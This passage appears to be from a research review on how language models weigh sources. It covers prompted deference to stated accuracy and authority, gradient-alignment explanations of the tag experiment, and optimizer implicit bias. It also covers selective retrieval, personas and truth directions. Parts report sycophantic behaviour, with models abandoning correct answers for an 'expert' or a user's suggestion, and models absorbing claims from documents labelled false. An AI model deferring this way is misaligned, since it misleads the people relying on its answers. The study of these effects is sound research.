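Gemma responded strongly to a source's stated accuracy, while Claude responded mainly to the highest figure. GPT-5.4 rarely switched its answer and Qwen often did, but the stated accuracy made little difference to either. GPT-5.4's low rate of switching does not show that it judged sources best. The researchers had not told the models that the claims were false, and GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly without help, so a source that was right 90% of the time would usually have been a better guide than its own answer.

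The label "subject expert" had a large effect even without a figure. Pooled together, the four models switched 41.1% of their correct answers when the prompt said an expert had chosen the wrong option, compared with 12.5% when it said most people had. The smaller rates are hard to interpret because the audit doesn't report how often models switched to the same option after an irrelevant sentence.

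Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, calculated how much weight a source's suggestion should get, given its stated accuracy. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so its suggestion should change nothing. If a source is right less often than that, its suggestion is evidence against the option it suggests. If the source is right with probability r and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, then by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the log-odds of the suggested option should change by log(3r/(1 − r)). Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't.

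The test used Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with at least 200 answers sampled per question in each condition. Both models shifted substantially towards the suggested option even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time, or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

Suggestions from "my dog" raised the log-odds of the suggested option by at least 2 on average, enough to take an option from 25% to about 71%. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average increase was still about 0.44, enough to take the same option to 34%. The models did respond to plain rejection, becoming less likely to choose an option when a professor said it was not the answer.

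Guo and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward models for following hints. When they rewarded a small network for choosing the suggested answer on an artificial task, it learned to follow even a source that provided no information. They did not have the training records of the real models, so they present this only as a possible cause.

The larger Gemma model was highly sensitive to the stated accuracy, unlike the smaller one. Size may explain this difference, but the smaller model also reasoned before answering, and the two studies measured different outcomes.

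### A track record in the prompt

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave models evidence closer to the record of accuracy in the tag experiment, but put it in the prompt rather than in the training data. In an invented village, two people forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave a new river forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

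Guan then asked about the causes of events in the village, such as a recurring fever. Five models also favoured the better forecaster's explanation when the cause was natural, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. When the explanation involved spirits, the advantage was at most 5.8 points. The models had rated the spiritual explanations very unlikely, which left little room for a difference between forecasters. But for four of the five, the advantage was still smaller for spiritual explanations when the models answered as villagers who believed in spirits and rated those explanations much higher.

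All the models trusted the better forecaster less about natural causes when he said a river spirit guided him than when he said he read a measuring post, even though his record was the same in both cases.

In another test, Guan attributed vague New Age statements to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had rated the scientist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models mostly rated the spiritual leader higher, but mostly switched to the scientist when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. This suggests that models favour sources that fit the subject, as do the choices of medical journal in Khan and colleagues' test. Guan's test used only two statements of each kind.

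If learning in training has the same limits, a source that is accurate about one subject might gain little influence on what a model learns about another subject. The tag experiment could not show this, because all the statements in its main version were about the identities of famous people.

### Before and after post-training

Guan's data cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) separated them by comparing base models with their finished versions in several model families. In base models, a suggestion from a stranger whom the prompt called unreliable had about as much effect as merely mentioning the option. A professor's suggestion or the user's own opinion added about one logit more, which multiplies the odds of an answer by roughly 2.7. Post-training added a small discount for the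 unreliable stranger in every family. It also raised the extra effect of the professor and the user to between two and four logits in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in Llama 3.1.

Some deference to authority therefore seems to come from pretraining, while the discount for a source marked as unreliable comes mainly from post-training. Other comparisons also find that post-training changes tendencies that already exist:

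- *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the components of Llama-3.1-8B that carry a stated opinion were present in the base model, and that instruction tuning strengthened them.
- *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) found that four base models already gave different weight to text in the user's and the assistant's turns, but attributed finished models' high susceptibility to misinformation from users to instruction tuning.
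- *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that post-training raised a measure of resistance to false assertions from 0.16 to 0.42 on mathematical problems, but only from 0.34 to 0.35 on common-sense questions.

Khan and colleagues found that two models with the same Llama base but different post-training had markedly different preferences between sources. A finished model's preferences are therefore a poor guide to what it learned in pretraining.

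Base models are a better guide, but their preferences could still come from text about professors rather than from learning more from what professors wrote. None of these studies measured how much a model had internalized from the sources it preferred. Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining without web addresses gives models a poor basis for telling sources apart. They suggest that models pretrained with addresses might do better on their test, but the existing models of this kind are small and lack modern post-training.

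## Can gradient descent by itself produce trust in a source?

In the second stage of the tag experiment, the loss did not reward models for learning more from one tag than from the other, but they did so anyway. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent could cause this through gradient alignment, the degree to which two training examples change the model's parameters in the same direction. Their measurements support part of this explanation. After stage one, training on a new definition would already be expected to help a model more with questions about the alias if the definition had the reliable tag. It is less clear whether this difference came from a built-in tendency of gradient descent or whether the models learned it from the stage-one data.

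### How an update on one text affects another

Suppose a model trains on the definition "qwerty bgn Darwin" but never on the question "What did bgn do?". Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on the definition, and g_q the gradient of the loss on the question with the answer "Scientist". The update subtracts ηg_d from the parameters, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on the question changes by about

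−η (g_d · g_q)

The dot product g_d · g_q multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. The formula works because each entry of g_q is the rate at which the question's loss changes as one parameter moves, and the matching entry of −ηg_d is how far that parameter moves.

In a network with two parameters, a step size of 0.01 and g_d = (3, 4), an update on the definition lowers its loss by about 0.01 × (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = 0.25. If g_q = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, and the loss on the question falls by about 0.24, although the model has not trained on the question. If g_q = (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the gradients are at right angles and the update leaves the loss on the question roughly unchanged.

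Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it compares only their directions. All three gradients here have length 5, so dividing each dot product by 25 gives a cosine of 0.96 for the aligned pair and 0 for the other.

The loss on the definition falls by 0.25 in both cases, so two definitions can be equally easy to learn as text but differ in how much they help the model answer questions. This matches the nearly identical training losses in the tag experiment.

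The formula leaves out how gradients change as the parameters move, so it describes the first few updates better than later ones. In terms of the formula, something in stage one must have made g_d · g_q larger for new definitions with the reliable tag, and the puzzle is what did.

### A penalty that nobody added

A side effect of how models train might produce trust in a source. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small batch of examples, called a minibatch, rather than the whole dataset. With infinitely small steps, it would follow a smooth downhill path on the full loss. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) derives the path it follows with real, finite steps.

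The idea is easiest to see with ordinary gradient descent on the whole dataset. Let g be the gradient of the loss L, and let H describe how g changes as the parameters move. One step moves the parameters by −ηg. A smooth path covering the same distance would adjust its direction on the way and move them by about −ηg + (η²/2)Hg. Because the finite step lacks the second term, it ends up where a smooth path would have ended on a slightly different loss, L + (η/4)‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient.

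For SGD, Smith and colleagues showed that the average result of one epoch, taken over all possible orders of the batches, stays close to the smooth path on

L(θ) + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇L_k(θ)‖²

where m is the number of batches, L_k is the loss on batch k, and the sum runs over all the batches. SGD thus behaves as if it were minimizing the loss plus a penalty on the size of the minibatch gradients. The penalty splits into two parts:

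(η/4) ‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖²

The first part measures the size of the full gradient. The second is the variance between batches, or how far the batch gradients lie from their average. The table shows both for two batches, using the gradients from the earlier example and leaving out the common factor η/4.

| Gradients of the two batches | Size of the full gradient | Variance between batches | Total |
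|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (4, 3), aligned | 24.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| (3, 4) and (4, −3), at right angles | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues rely on the variance part of the penalty, pointing out that penalizing variance rewards alignment if the lengths of the gradients stay fixed. That is true of the variance alone, but the table shows that when the batch gradients keep their lengths, the other part of the penalty grows by exactly as much as the variance shrinks. The full penalty rewards short batch gradients, and it rewards agreement between batches only when it compares parameter settings with the same full gradient. The theorem therefore supports gradient alignment less directly than it first appears.

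The two parts also depend differently on the batch size. When SGD draws batches of B examples at random from a dataset of N, the variance part is on average proportional to

(η/B) × (N − B)/(N − 1)

With a large dataset and a constant learning rate η, increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 cuts the effect of variance between batches to about an eighth. The effect vanishes when a batch contains the whole dataset. If this variance is responsible for the models' sensitivity to tags, that sensitivity should weaken as batches grow and disappear in full-batch training.

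Smith and colleagues tested their theory on image classifiers. When they trained with very small steps and explicitly added the penalty to the loss, test accuracy rose, and the best strength for the added penalty equalled the best step size for ordinary training. This supports their claim that the hidden penalty exists and can improve generalization. However, they assume that the step size multiplied by the number of batches in an epoch is small, which they call "an extreme approximation". They add that the penalty may not help with every model or dataset.

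### Two steps in a row

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) make a more direct argument about alignment in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. They studied the meta-learning method MAML and their own simpler method, Reptile, which takes several ordinary training steps on one task and then moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result. Unlike MAML, Reptile does not explicitly optimize for parameters that learn well, so they wanted to know why it works.

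Suppose training takes one step on batch 1 and then one on batch 2, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two batches at the starting point. The first step moves the parameters by −ηg₁. By the time of the second step, the gradient on batch 2 has therefore changed to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ describes how that gradient changes with the parameters. The two steps together subtract

η (g₁ + g₂ − ηH₂g₁)

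The terms g₁ and g₂ lower the loss on each batch. Averaged over both orders of the batches, H₂g₁ in the last term equals half the gradient of g₁ · g₂. Its sign in the update moves the parameters in a direction that increases this dot product. Taking two steps in a row therefore pushes a model towards parameters where learning from one batch helps with the other.

MAML's update contains the same term. With two steps, the term is four times as strong relative to the ordinary gradient in MAML as in Reptile. In both methods, its relative strength grows with the step size and the number of steps, although the derivation holds only while the product of the two is small. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this shared term to link ordinary training to meta-learning.

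The two derivations use different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, even though one shows training making gradients shorter and the other shows it making their dot products larger. The terms that raise the dot products also appear in the derivation by Smith and colleagues, but a smooth downhill path contains them too. They arise because training changes direction along the way instead of taking one big step from the starting point. The relative strength of Nichol and colleagues' alignment term therefore doesn't depend on batch size, so an experiment that varies the batch size mainly tests the penalty on variance.

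Nichol and colleagues also compare batches from a single task. In the tag experiment, each batch mixed texts about many aliases, so the same pressure would act on every pair of examples, including pairs of unrelated examples.

### Why one tag would benefit more

Neither derivation distinguishes between a reliable tag and an unreliable one. To do so, Krasheninnikov and colleagues must also assume that alignment is easier to achieve for the reliable tag, which they suggest only as a possibility.

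For xyz, a network can easily align the gradients because strengthening the link to Cleopatra lowers the loss on both the definition and the answers. For abc, aligning them would require the network to change so that learning "abc is Socrates" made "UK" a more likely answer, which contradicts what it learned about Socrates in pretraining. The pull towards alignment may be equally strong for both tags, but the training data counteract it only for abc.

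The full hypothesis is that stage one moves the model to parameters where the gradients of definitions and their questions are more aligned for reliable definitions than for unreliable ones. Updates on new definitions with the reliable tag would then also shift the answers to questions about the new aliases, as in the two-parameter example.

The hypothesis also assumes that alignment learned on 1,000 old aliases carries over to new ones through the tag alone. The derivations don't guarantee this, so it has to be measured.

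### What the gradients looked like

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured gradient alignment on the stage-two aliases in models trained only on stage-one data. They computed the gradient of each new definition and of each question about its alias, treating the gradients of all the model's parameters as a single vector. They averaged the similarity between the definition's gradient and the questions' gradients, first over the questions and then over the definitions. They did the same for the stage-one aliases. The table gives the results at the end of stage one.

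| Measure | New aliases (10 runs) | Stage-one aliases (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Higher for the reliable tag | Higher for the reliable tag |
| Cosine similarity | Higher for the reliable tag | Higher for the reliable tag |
| Squared distance (a smaller distance means more alignment) | No difference, or larger for the reliable tag | Smaller for the reliable tag |

The paper plots the cosine similarities but doesn't give their values in the text, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The result for new aliases is still the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because the reliable tag made the models' gradients point in a more useful direction before they had trained on any of the new definitions.

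Squared distance is the measure closest to the theory, because the variance part of the SGD penalty is made up of squared distances between gradients, but it is also the one measure that shows no effect on new aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to length, since both the definitions and the questions had longer gradients under the reliable tag. This is plausible, because longer gradients can be far apart even when they are aligned. For example, the aligned gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a squared distance of 2. If both were five times as long, the squared distance would be 50, the same as between (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. The dot product, which determines the effect of a small step, was higher for the reliable tag. But a penalty on batch gradients should make gradients shorter, so the theory does not predict the longer gradients under the reliable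 tag.

The models were so large that only a few gradients fit in memory at once, so the researchers could not compare every pair of texts. They compared each definition only with questions about its own alias. Definitions with the reliable tag may therefore have been better aligned with questions in general. Comparing the definition of bgn with a sample of questions about other aliases would test this.

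*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) presents a method for training models to reason that rewards correct solutions whose gradients resemble those of an expert's solution. It assumes that two solutions using the same reasoning have nearly parallel gradients, with a cosine close to 1. The full gradient would take too much computation to find for every solution, so the method uses only the gradient at the network's output layer. The method does not deal with sources. A similar shortcut might allow far more comparisons between definitions and questions, though it could miss differences in the layers that store facts.

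### Larger batches

The first experiments varied the batch size. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning* (2023), an earlier version of the research, trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the data from both stages at once. The difference between the tags shrank as the batches grew and effectively disappeared in full-batch training. The paper presented the experiment as a test of the gradient-alignment hypothesis, and the result matched the prediction from Smith and colleagues' theory.

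In their 2024 paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the test with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The effect again faded as the batches grew, and it was essentially gone with batches of about 16,000 examples, nearly the whole dataset. This time, however, they reported that the models also did worse on every group of aliases as the batches grew. A model that has learned little from any definition can show little preference between definitions. They concluded that the fading is hard to attribute to the implicit bias of SGD.

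Training every model until it stopped improving removes the objection that large batches simply allowed fewer updates, but it does not ensure that the models ended up equally good. For the smaller model, the trend may also reverse at a batch size of 32, the small end of the range, where the theory predicts the strongest effect. With only five runs per batch size, this apparent reversal could be chance.

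Changing the step size along with the batch size would be a better control. The variance part of the penalty depends on η/B, so doubling both leaves it almost unchanged. If the effect depends on that penalty, it should persist with larger batches when the step size grows in proportion, at least until the steps become too large for the theory to apply.

### The wrong optimizer

Smith and colleagues' theorem is about plain SGD, but the main language-model experiments did not use plain SGD. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, the researchers primarily used Adafactor, an adaptive optimizer, meaning one that rescales each parameter's update based on the recent size of its gradients. The image experiment used AdamW, which is also adaptive.

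Rescaling matters even for the simple argument about a single update. Suppose an optimizer evened out the entries of g_d = (3, 4), so that the parameters moved in the direction −(1, 1). The dot product of (1, 1) with g_q = (4, −3) is 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 0, so the update would slightly help with a question that plain SGD would not have affected. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured cosine similarities between ordinary gradients, which predict the effect of an Adafactor update only roughly.

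The hidden penalty also depends on the optimizer. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies a similar analysis to Adam, the most common adaptive optimizer, and its relative RMSProp. The correction involves roughly the sum of the gradients' absolute values instead of their squared length. It either penalizes that sum or works against reducing it, depending on the optimizer's settings and the stage of training, and the paper describes the second case as typical. An adaptive optimizer may therefore often push in the opposite direction from SGD.

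*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) found that batch size also matters for Adam, but in a more complicated way. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and two settings control how long these memories last. A longer memory for the squares strengthens the push against regularization when batches are large, but can offset that push when batches are small. Experiments, including pretraining with a single pass through the data, supported the qualitative predictions. The paper studied how sharply curved the loss is around the final parameters and did not measure alignment between related texts.

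Neither analysis covers Adafactor. Together they weaken the argument that the tag effect fades with larger batches because SGD's penalty fades, since the optimizer in those experiments probably had a different penalty. The effect also appears under both Adafactor and AdamW, which suggests that it does not depend on the exact form of the SGD result.

### Cause or consequence

A more basic problem is that alignment may describe the effect without explaining it. A high value of g_d · g_q means that a small update on the definition will improve the answer to the question, so finding high values for new definitions with the reliable tag is close to measuring the tag effect before it happens. The measurement does show that the difference was already present in the parameters at the end of stage one and did not develop over the 40 or so updates of stage two, but it does not show why stage one created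 the difference.

Ordinary learning could have produced this trust. A network might store definitions with each tag in a separate place and read from each place with some strength when it answers a question. In stage one, reading the reliable definitions lowers the loss on the answers, so training might raise the reading strength for their tag to 0.9 and leave the other at 0.1. When a new definition arrives, the question's gradient with respect to the stored content is proportional to the reading strength. If the definitions themselves have equal gradients, the dot product of the definition's and question's gradients is nine times as large for the reliable tag. Full-batch training, which has no variance between batches, could produce such a network just as well.

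In that network, gradient alignment results from how the model learned to answer questions. This is a form of selective retrieval, the hypothesis that a model stores claims from all sources but learns to draw on the claims from useful ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider the two hypotheses compatible, since gradient alignment explains why training would produce the behaviour and selective retrieval explains how the parameters could represent it.

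A transformer could do something similar. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) derives the gradients of a transformer that learns facts made up of a subject, a relation and an answer. The gradient that connects a subject to its answer is multiplied by the weight that sets how strongly the model attends to that subject, so training on a fact changes the model more when this weight is larger. The equations contain no sources, so applying them to define tags is an extrapolation. But they show that a learned weight can control how much a model learns from a text, without any hidden penalty.

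Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that their results support gradient alignment as part of the mechanism, but say it is unclear what produces the alignment and whether the implicit bias of SGD is responsible. They also leave open whether random forests show the tag effect. Random forests do not normally learn by gradient descent, so if they showed the effect, gradient alignment could not be the general explanation.

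Smith and colleagues' test on image classifiers suggests a way to separate the two possibilities in language models. Researchers could train with plain SGD and large batches, add the penalty on minibatch gradients to the loss explicitly, and compare models that answer questions equally well overall. If the penalty causes the tag effect, adding it should restore the gap between the tags. If the models instead learned which definitions to use, the gap should depend on how much they rely on definitions, and the penalty should make little difference. Smith and colleagues found that computing the penalty typically made training take five to ten times as much computation. That would still be practical for the task with whole numbers, because training its small network from scratch took about three hours on one graphics processor.

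## Do models work out what kind of source wrote a text?

Gradient alignment describes how training on one text changes a model's answers about another, but not what the model has learned about the sources. Other explanations propose that a model stores claims from each source separately and learns which store to use, that it learns a tag means "true" or "false", or that it works out which source is reliable because that best explains the data. A broader hypothesis, latent source inference, is that a model infers an unstated source or type of author behind a text and treats its claims accordingly. Each idea has some experimental support, mostly from small models, but few experiments test whether the proposed representations affect how much a model internalizes.

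### What an ideal reasoner would do

Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.2, and a source that is right 90% of the time then asserts it. The probability that the claim is true and the source is right is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that the claim is false and the source is wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. By Bayes' rule, the claim's new probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. If the source is right 50% of the time, the probability stays at 0.2. If the source is right only 10% of the time, its assertion is evidence against the claim, and the probability falls to about 0.03.

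The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers and that the source is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. With more possible answers, a source that is right half the time is still informative. For example, a definition might refer to any of 4,000 equally likely people. If a source names the right person half the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other 3,999, its answer raises the probability of the person it names from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2.

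Combining several sources also requires their errors to be independent. If two independent sources, each right 90% of the time, assert the claim, its probability rises from 0.69 with one source to about 0.95 with both. If one source merely copied the other, the probability stays at 0.69.

By this standard, the models in the tag experiment relied too little on the sources' records. After stage one, an ideal reasoner would have accepted almost every new definition with the reliable tag and rejected almost every one with the unreliable tag. The models treated the two tags only slightly differently.

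Guo and colleagues found another departure from Bayes' rule. Qwen and Gemma moved further towards a predictor's suggestion when the predictor's accuracy stated in the prompt was 1% than when it was 5%.

### Storing claims by source

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe how selective retrieval could produce the tag effect. In stage one, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, perhaps only because the tags are different strings. It learns to retrieve the reliable tag's definitions more often because they help it predict the training answers. In stage two, the model stores new definitions near old ones with the same tag, so it also retrieves more of the new definitions with the reliable tag.

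The nearly identical training losses on the two kinds of definition fit this idea.

To use a definition according to its tag, a model might need to recover some trace of the tag when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this trace in models that had finished stage one. They recorded the models' activations on test questions about aliases, then trained linear probes on some aliases and tested them on others, using questions of one type and aliases of equal length. One probe was trained to predict whether an alias had a definition in the training data, and another to predict which tag the definition carried. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either task.

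| Order of words in the definition | Probe detects that a definition existed | Probe identifies the tag | Models favour the reliable tag when asked who a new alias is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, person (standard) | No | No | Yes |
| Alias, tag, person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reversal curse probably explains the difference. A model trained on "xyz qwerty Cleopatra" learns to predict the tag right after the alias, so a later question about xyz may lead the model to recall the tag. A model trained on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" learns to predict the alias from the tag, but not the tag from the alias.

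The preference for the reliable tag appeared under the standard order even though the probe did not detect the tag. This is evidence against the idea that, when it answers, the model recognizes that an alias came from a bad source and discounts the definition. Because the tag matched the correctness of the definition perfectly in stage one, the researchers conclude that the model is probably not working out whether an alias had a correct definition either.

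A refined version of selective retrieval remains possible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model may look only where it stored the reliable definitions and retrieve random noise when it finds nothing there. It would then not need to store the tag for each alias. They find this plausible, but they don't see why one couldn't tell from the activations that the model had retrieved noise.

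The probes may also have missed information in the activations. Models answered questions about aliases with reliable definitions better than questions about aliases with none, so the definitions must have changed the activations somehow, yet the probe could not detect whether an alias had a definition. A linear probe detects a feature only if the feature has roughly the same direction for every alias. Each definition names a different person, so its effect on the activations could differ from alias to alias.

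The same kind of probe can recover other facts about an alias's history. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to identify the stage of training in which it had learned about an alias. It was right about 80% of the time on aliases left out of this fine-tuning. Even after 30 further passes through all the data mixed together, a probe could still tell the first dataset from the last with about 63% accuracy. Models can therefore keep information about a fact's origin that the training objective does not require. Researchers could fine-tune a model in the same way to identify the tag behind an alias, which would be a stronger test than the failed probe.

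### Learning what a tag means

Another possibility is that stage one teaches the model that the tags mean something like "is" and "is not". The model would then read the stage-two definitions as "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie", so it would link bgn to Darwin but not qwe to Curie.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by skipping stage one and training a model only on new definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model already knew these words from pretraining. When asked who an alias was, it did better on the "is" definitions. On questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, it did no better on "is" than on "is not".

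With random tags, the gap appeared on both types of question, so words with a known meaning reproduced only part of the effect. The comparison is imperfect because stage one also gives the model practice in using definitions to answer questions about attributes, and the model trained on "is" and "is not" had none.

The researchers call the idea an insightful interpretation but not a principled explanation, because it would not have allowed anyone to predict the result.

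Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models fine-tuned on documents flagging a claim as false came to believe the claim. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents repeated the denial many times or were presented as coming from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. When the documents included specific corrections, such as the name of the athlete who really won a race, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

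If plain statements that a claim is false do so little during training, a random string that had only come to mean "false" would probably do little too. But unlike these warnings and those in Slocum and colleagues' documents, the tags had a record of accuracy. Nothing in the training data showed the model that heeding a warning would help it predict other text.

### Reliability as the best explanation

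The idea that models infer reliability by abduction comes from a short discussion of related work in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. The paper's experiments instead tested whether models could infer which chatbot had produced some text.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. They then gave the models a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked them for their name.

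Given at least one example of a German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no examples. It did not identify the other two chatbots. Part of the reason may be that "Albatross" and "Axolotl" take more tokens to write than "Pangolin", but this would not explain why GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour. GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of abduction.

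In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a steadily larger share of words beginning with vowels. A model that had first read the chatbot descriptions learned this faster, reaching a share of 50% after four rounds, while a model that had not read them needed seven. The model that had read them also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but the rate fell from the second round onwards and by the sixth was lower than before the training. The researchers cannot tell whether this fall is evidence against abduction or a sign that the model was forgetting the descriptions.

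There are two proposed ways a model could infer a chatbot's name from its German replies. It could work in steps, from the replies to a description of the behaviour and then to the name. Or training could have tied the name and the description together so closely that activating one activates the other. Only the stepwise process would let a model answer a question such as which chatbot would *not* have written a reply.

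The same distinction applies to sources. A model might learn more from new statements with a tag merely because it had associated that tag with successful predictions. If it had instead inferred the tag's reliability in steps, it should also be able to use that conclusion elsewhere, for instance to say which of two tags is usually wrong. The support for abduction comes from one chatbot in the first experiment and a different one in the second, so it is weak evidence about sources.

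### Truthful personas

The tags in the synthetic experiments name the source, but ordinary text often doesn't. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an early account of how a model could infer the source anyway. They treat pretraining text as the work of many "agents", such as a health agency or a conspiracy website. Accurate agents share features, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them into a truthful "persona". The model infers a persona from a question's wording and answers as that persona would.

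Joshi and colleagues first tested whether they could predict, from the question alone, if a model would answer truthfully. They gave Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA and trained linear probes on its activations from before it began to answer. The best probe had an F1 score of about 65%, which is above chance but far from reliable. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) The researchers suggest that the probe detects the style of a question or a false assumption in it.

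They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers, as judged by another model, rose from 39% to 74%. When they fine-tuned it on false answers instead, the share fell to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement, so practice at answering questions did not cause the gain.

Part of the gain could come from the model simply learning to say "no" more often. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA because many of its questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%, which is clearer evidence that the training had a general effect.

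To connect personas with training data, the researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with a token naming an agent. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and some agents used the true one more often than others did. The researchers trained the model on a new agent's equations for three operators and tested how it completed that agent's equations for a fourth.

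When the other agents in the data were consistently accurate or consistently inaccurate, the model gave mostly true answers on the fourth operator for a new agent that had been accurate on the first three, and mostly false answers for one that had been inaccurate on them. When each of the other agents was accurate on a different set of operators, the model gave false answers for the most accurate new agent. The researchers think it copied the most similar agent in its data, which had the fourth operator wrong. A model may therefore extend a source's record from one subject to another only if its data contain a group of sources whose accuracy carries over between subjects.

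In the same experiment, linear probes applied just before the model wrote an answer could recover the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and the false one in 79 to 96%, whichever agent the equation named. Probes for an unrelated answer did much worse. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and picks one according to the persona. If large models also retrieve selectively in this way, a claim from an unreliable source could remain in the model and reappear when a prompt resembles that source's writing.

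The arithmetic prompts always named an agent, whereas the questions in the tag experiment mentioned no source. The arithmetic results therefore show that a model can imitate a named source according to its record, but not which source's beliefs the model adopts as its own when the prompt names none.

### Why truth might be worth tracking

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* why a model might distinguish true from false text without cues from its style. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax would be more likely than other texts to say that the Earth is flat.

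In their simplified version, each text makes two claims. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores the link gives the correct second claim a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first claim against its memory can do better, by predicting the correct second claim confidently after a correct first one and spreading its probability widely after a wrong one. With many possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second claim by an average of

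−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

The gain is 1 bit if half the texts are correct and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Tracking truth therefore still has some benefit for a model when falsehoods are rare.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on such data, with 99% of the texts correct. The model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but a linear probe began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second claim after a false first one. It had learned to subtract the attribute it observed from the one it had memorized. When the two matched, they cancelled out and left a shorter vector. A later step that rescales every vector to a standard length then made the model's next prediction more confident.

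Larger language models are similarly sensitive. When Llama 3 8B predicted which language a person speaks, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues partly counteracted this by calculating a "truth direction" from the average difference between the model's activations on true and false statements, then adding it to the model's activations.

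The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain or not. About 2% of the events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. But in labelling schemes of this type, the label marks an event that the text presents as not having happened. An article that correctly reports that a bill didn't pass and a minister didn't resign would contribute two such events. The result therefore shows that statements that something didn't happen cluster, which doesn't establish that false claims do.

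In the toy model, truth also means whatever attribute appears most often with a subject in the training data, and every falsehood is random. The randomness matters because Krestnikov found random errors easier to filter out than consistent ones. In a control he ran on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer received about 55% of the probability when false answers were random, but about 43% when the choice of false answer followed a pattern the model could learn. Krestnikov withdrew his earlier claim to have shown that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, after two experiments designed to demonstrate this turned out to measure something else.

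Two papers also raise doubts about how much a truth direction represents. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on a model's early layers may detect surface features, such as whether a sentence is negated. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models contain both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that the general ones may have no causal effect on whether the model's output is truthful.

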